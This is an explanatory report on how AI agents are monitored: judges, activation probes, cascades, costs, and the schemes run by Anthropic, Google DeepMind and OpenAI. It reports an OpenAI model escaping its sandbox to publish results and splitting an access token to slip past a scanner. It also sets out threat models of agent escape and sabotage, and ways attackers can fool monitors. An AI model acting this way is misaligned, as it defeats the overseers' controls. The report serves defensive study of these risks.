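Rewording a judge's policy can also change its verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues tested rewrites that three people had to agree were equivalent to the original. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the judge did. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such extra changes, so stronger judges may be less sensitive to wording, though one model is too little evidence to be sure. An operator who rewords a judge's policy should still recalibrate the threshold.

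A judge's error rates also depend on how hard the cases are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Anthropic's monitor in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. The monitor blocked 19.8% of permitted actions (22 of 111) and allowed 81.0% of forbidden ones (115 of 142). Anthropic measured corresponding rates of 0.4% and 17% on real actions. A second-hand summary of one small test is weak evidence, but the large difference suggests that neither pair of figures applies to every workload.

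Updating a model changes the activations that a probe reads, which can change the probe's scores. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Light fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven close to useless.

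The damage depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, while probes that distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones that resemble them had one in only 8%. The activations usually still contained the information, but in a slightly different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a follow-up test, this restored all 111 damaged probes. An operator would most want to know how often a probe raises false alarms after an update if the old threshold is kept, but Duan didn't measure this.

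An operator can spot a rise in false alarms without labelling anything, whether the cause is a model update or a change of tasks. Harm is so rare that the share of runs that raise an alarm is almost the same as the false-positive rate. In the company with 100,000 runs a day, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 1,008 alarms a day, and if that number doubles overnight, the extra alarms are probably false. A loss of recall is much harder to notice, because a fall from 80% to 40% would only reduce the daily count from 1,008 to 1,004. To detect it, the operator has to plant known harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches.

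### When someone adapts to the monitor

The guarantee behind a certified threshold depends on future harmless cases resembling the calibration cases. A guardrail can break this condition even without an attacker, because agents retry blocked calls or look for another route, and traces from before the operator switched it on contain none of that behaviour.

The threshold doesn't guarantee the monitor's recall, which falls when an attacker changes tactics. A recall of 80% is an average over a fixed set of attacks. If an attacker finds an attack that the monitor misses and keeps using it, recall against that attacker is close to zero. The attacks in SLEIGHT-Bench that a strong judge missed in all ten trials would be ideal for this. Keeping detection methods secret offers limited protection. Axelsson expected that vendors of intrusion detectors couldn't keep their detection patterns from would-be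 intruders, and that more capable intruders would vary their methods to avoid matching those patterns.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. An attacker could plant suspicious text where many agents will read it, flood the reviewers with alarms about runs in which the agent ignored the text, and hide a real attack among them. Axelsson repeats old advice about burglar alarms, which is to break in while the building is in normal use because the guards are used to false alarms then.

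Attackers can exploit frequent recalibration. Axelsson warns that an attacker can train an anomaly detector to classify illegitimate activity as normal. Similarly, if an operator resets the threshold every week from recent traffic, an attacker could send many odd but harmless requests, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send a harmful one. The operator can make this harder by keeping a fixed set of calibration cases that outsiders can't add to, and by investigating why scores have risen before raising the threshold.

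## Cost, access and the combination of monitors

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an operator has to pay for the monitor and wait for its results. Some monitors also need data that only the model's developer has. To limit cost and delay, companies tend to check everything with a cheap monitor and use an expensive one only for the few cases that look suspicious.

### Computing cost and delay

| Monitor | Added computing | Delay per check | Who can run it |
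|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on tool calls | Almost none | About a millisecond | Whoever runs the harness |
| Probe on the agent's activations | Almost none | Almost none | Whoever runs the model |
| Judge that answers in one word | A short model call | Tens of milliseconds | Anyone with the trace |
| Judge that reasons before answering | A long model call | Seconds | Anyone with the trace |

The last delay is only a rough guide, because it depends on how much the judge writes.

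*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a judge, takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

The compute a judge uses also depends on how often it rereads the trace. For a run of 100 steps of 500 tokens each, a judge that reads the finished run once processes 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each step processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million. Caching reduces this, because a server can store intermediate results for text it has already processed and compute only the new part.

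*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay of a judge that Uber runs in its products. The judge checks whether each user request fits the agent's intended job before the agent receives it, and does the same for each reply before the user sees it. Uber wanted at least 90% of these checks to take less than 100 milliseconds. At 5 to 50 requests a second on one accelerator chip, the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and longer than 104 milliseconds at the heaviest. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

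The judge is fast partly because it writes a single token, "allow" or "block". Instructions and policy make up about 93% of its input, and the server can reuse its computation on them. The test also limited each input to 4,096 tokens. The 100-step run above would exceed that limit by its ninth step, so these figures don't apply to a judge that reads whole runs.

Uber also gave up some security to meet its delay target. In an earlier comparison, the model it chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests but let through 15% of a set of attacks. A slower model let through 7%, but Uber rejected it because its median delay was 150 milliseconds. The fastest model, with 3 billion parameters, blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

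Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. But it doesn't check tool calls. In the invoice run, the user's request and the agent's closing message are both acceptable, so the guardrail would probably pass both and miss the leak that happens between them.

### Keeping the records

A monitor that reviews runs later needs a record of them. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Even if the bank were willing to pay, other companies would hold parts of the record and not share them.

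Activations take up far more space than text. Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 activation values per token in each of its 42 layers. At two bytes per value, the activations from a 50,000-token run would fill about 15 gigabytes, compared with roughly 200 kilobytes for the text. Saving only the text and recomputing the activations when they are needed therefore takes much less storage.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating monitoring on high-stakes agents, such as one that checks loans for compliance rather than one that summarises meetings. They point to network security, where engineers may log only one data packet in 1,000. Such sampling is useful for following trends, but it is bad at finding rare harm. In the company with 10 harmful runs among 100,000 a day, recording one run in 1,000 would capture a harmful run about once every 100 days.

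### Who can run which monitor

A company that uses a closed model through an API usually receives no activations, and often gets only a summary of the model's reasoning or none of it. It can still run rules and judges on the agent's messages and tool calls, but only the model's developer can do full white-box monitoring. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read both the activations and the full reasoning. Jiao and Anderson's probe is a partial workaround for closed models because it reads the activations of a second, open model.

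The developer, however, doesn't know the customer's business. A developer's monitor might detect the planted line in the invoice, but the model's activations don't show whether the outside address belongs to the company's accountant. Anthropic therefore lets Claude Code users list the domains, storage and code-hosting accounts they trust. By default, its judge treats only the user's current code repository as trusted.

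Hosting affects black-box monitors too. Uber also tried closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, but sending each message to an outside server took too long to meet the latency target consistently. Uber therefore runs an open model on its own hardware.

### Blocking first or reviewing later

A guardrail that blocks actions delays every action it checks. If a run has 100 tool calls, a 60-millisecond check adds six seconds, while a judge that reasons for five seconds adds more than eight minutes. A review after the run adds no delay and can use the whole run as evidence, but the harm may already have happened. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

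Some simple arithmetic helps to choose between them. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through, and D the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

pH > (1 − p)D, which means p > D / (D + H).

If leaking the supplier list would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly holding an email, the monitor should hold the email whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 1%. An action does less harm if someone can easily undo it, and if the harm is only four times that of a wrong hold, the threshold rises to 20%. A monitor's raw score usually isn't a reliable probability, so an operator would first have to check how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful.

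According to Partnership on AI, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on its "affordances" (such as the ability to choose its own tools or remember things between sessions), the stakes of its actions, and whether those actions can be reversed. Some actions can be reversed only under certain conditions, like a hotel booking with a cancellation deadline. In the invoice run, an operator could let the agent read files without delay and hold only the two emails for a slower check.

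Publishing something is particularly hard to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test, based on a public contest, in which an internal model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and then submitted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

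### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a company's agents take 2 million steps a day. A probe checks every step and passes the most suspicious 2% to a model judge, which therefore makes 40,000 calls a day instead of 2 million. If the probe costs c₁ per step, the judge costs c₂ per call, and the probe passes on a share q of the steps, then

average cost per step = c₁ + q × c₂.

Since the probe costs almost nothing, the company pays about 2% of what it would cost to judge every step.

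The saving comes with some missed cases. Suppose 100 of the steps are harmful and each monitor has a recall of 90%. The probe passes 90 of the harmful steps to the judge, which flags 81 of them, so the cascade's recall is 81%. This assumes that the judge catches 90% of the harmful steps it receives. If the company measured the judge's recall on all harmful steps, its recall on the ones it receives from the probe could be higher or lower, depending on whether the two monitors miss the same steps.

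The next table shows the combined recall of two monitors, each with 90% recall, under different assumptions. A cascade raises an alarm only if both monitors flag a step. The company could also run both on every step and raise an alarm if either flags it.

| Misses | Alarm if both flag | Alarm if either flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors miss the same cases | 90% | 90% |
| Misses are independent | 81% | 99% |
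| The monitors miss different cases | 80% | 100% |

If the probe and the judge share blind spots, the cascade's recall doesn't fall, because the probe never passes on the steps the judge would have missed. But even a perfect judge can't catch a step it never receives. To catch what the probe misses, the company needs another monitor that checks every step, and if that monitor has the same blind spots as the probe, it adds cost but no protection.

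Two judges that read the same text are likely to miss some of the same cases, so it makes sense to combine different kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on attempts to get dangerous information from a model. The scores of a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than the scores of two such classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers.

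Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a case usually causes more false alarms. Pal and colleagues at Uber saw a similar effect when they added a list of forbidden requests and replies to the instructions of a judge that had worked only from a list of permitted ones. In one benchmark test, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

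A cascade reduces false alarms, but the harmless cases that reach the judge are the ones that look most harmful. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code illustrates this. It starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no, and if the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions flagged | Overstepping actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
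|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step clears most of the filter's false alarms but still blocks about 4.7% of the harmless actions it receives (0.4 divided by 8.5). If the company's judge did the same, its 40,000 daily calls would produce about 1,900 false alarms and 81 correct alarms. The reasoning step also wrongly clears some harmful actions. The filter catches 93.4% of the overstepping actions and the full monitor catches 83%, so the reasoning step keeps about 89% of the correct flags, close to the 90% in the example.

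### Anthropic's cascade for conversations

Anthropic's successor to its constitutional classifiers is the best-measured cascade, although it guards conversations rather than agents' actions. It is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. They checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, so attackers could get harmful replies in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt.

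Cunningham and colleagues first replaced those checks with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected model, as it writes. When the probe's score gets too high, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

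Cost in the next table is relative to Anthropic's own version of the earlier design, which is not identical to the original system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
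| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the next stage. Part of the saving comes from Anthropic's move to newer and better-optimised models rather than from the cascade. In the version with two classifiers, compute fell by a factor of 5.4, and the new main classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of three.

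There is weaker evidence that the final system is also the most secure. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. With only one found, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all the earlier systems. The final system refuses slightly more ordinary requests than the two versions before it, though still very few.

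### When a correct alarm makes things worse

A monitor can predict failure well and still make an agent less successful once it intervenes. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail its task. This critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't trained on. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and warned the agent that it would probably fail. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run.

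The table shows task success without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Agent's model and benchmark | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% |
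| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% | 8.6% |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

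and the critic helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, Qwen failed about 89% of tasks. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points.

The results depended more on how the agent responded than on how well the critic predicted. MiniMax recovered after 12% of interventions, compared with 25% for GLM. A critic 23 times larger was no more accurate, and Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect predictions would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. They recommend a 50-task trial before switching on any intervention. This is sensible and takes few resources, but the estimate of d is rough when successes are as rare as on ALFWorld, because each pass through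 the trial has only about five successes to disrupt.

A safety monitor has a different goal, since stopping the supplier list from leaking is worthwhile even if the finance team never gets its summary. But a mistaken block can disrupt a good run in the same way, and the effect depends on what the agent does next. The warnings in this study contained only a prediction that the agent was likely to fail. Claude Code's monitor returns a reason for each block, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is available. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry.

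### Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent combines all the kinds of check described so far. Its fixed rules allow harmless tools, and they allow edits inside the project folder because version control makes those edits easy to review and undo. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the two-step judge. A probe also scans tool results for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt but doesn't block anything.

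The probe and the judge miss different things because the judge never receives the tool results that the probe scans. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own prose, in case it persuades the judge to approve an action it should block. Adding the prose and tool results back made the judge worse at catching overstepping. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

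When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's monitor receives the task as if a user had written it, so the task looks authorised. The judge therefore checks the task before the second agent starts and reviews that agent's actions when it finishes.

In most of the missed oversteps that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of each new wording outweighed the benefits.

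In August 2026, Anthropic published further tests. In the experiment where people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Apollo Research also inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the judge now caught half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

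Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test's evidence about OpenAI's Codex is clearer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% in "Auto-review" mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

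Monitoring also uses tokens. Anthropic stopped charging customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens the judge uses, which removes one reason to switch monitoring off.

### Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, June 2026) presents Google DeepMind's plan to protect its internal systems from capable AI that may not be fully aligned with the company's aims. *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) compares the approach to how companies guard against employees who might misuse their access.

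The plan starts with a list of threats modelled on a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The list has three categories (Fortune, 2026). An agent could escape control, for example by setting up a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself. It could sabotage its work, perhaps by quietly making safety research worse. Or it could do direct harm, such as stealing a model's weights.

According to The Decoder, the plan has four levels of detection and three of response. Detection includes monitoring of reasoning, actions and activations, and becomes stricter as models get better at evading it. Responses range from alerts after the fact to controls on access and the ability to shut an agent down. Tightening detection in stages avoids paying for the strictest monitoring before it is needed, but it relies on the company noticing when a model has become better at evading detection.

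Google DeepMind has tested a prototype monitor on a million coding-agent tasks, reviewing the agents' work afterwards. The Decoder reports that the results pointed to overzealous agents rather than malicious ones, which matches Anthropic's experience. This finding covers only the cases the monitor flagged.

### OpenAI's monitoring of whole runs

The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox also got past a check on individual actions. While working on a problem, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised both pieces and put them back together while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

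Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence was clearly an attempt to get around a restriction. This was also explicit in the model's reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read either could have caught it without complicated inference.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This relies on the user's review again, which has worked badly for permission prompts. Users may consider rarer and more substantial questions more carefully. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though they may also have more reason to object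 to a plan.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. One of the misses OpenAI rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage, but only because it happened to time out.

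OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was also combining activation classifiers with reasoning monitors and automated investigators. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. This rule favours safety, but it requires a low false-alarm rate. At 1,000 false alarms a day, staff would have to clear about 21 every half hour, day and night, to keep harmless work running.
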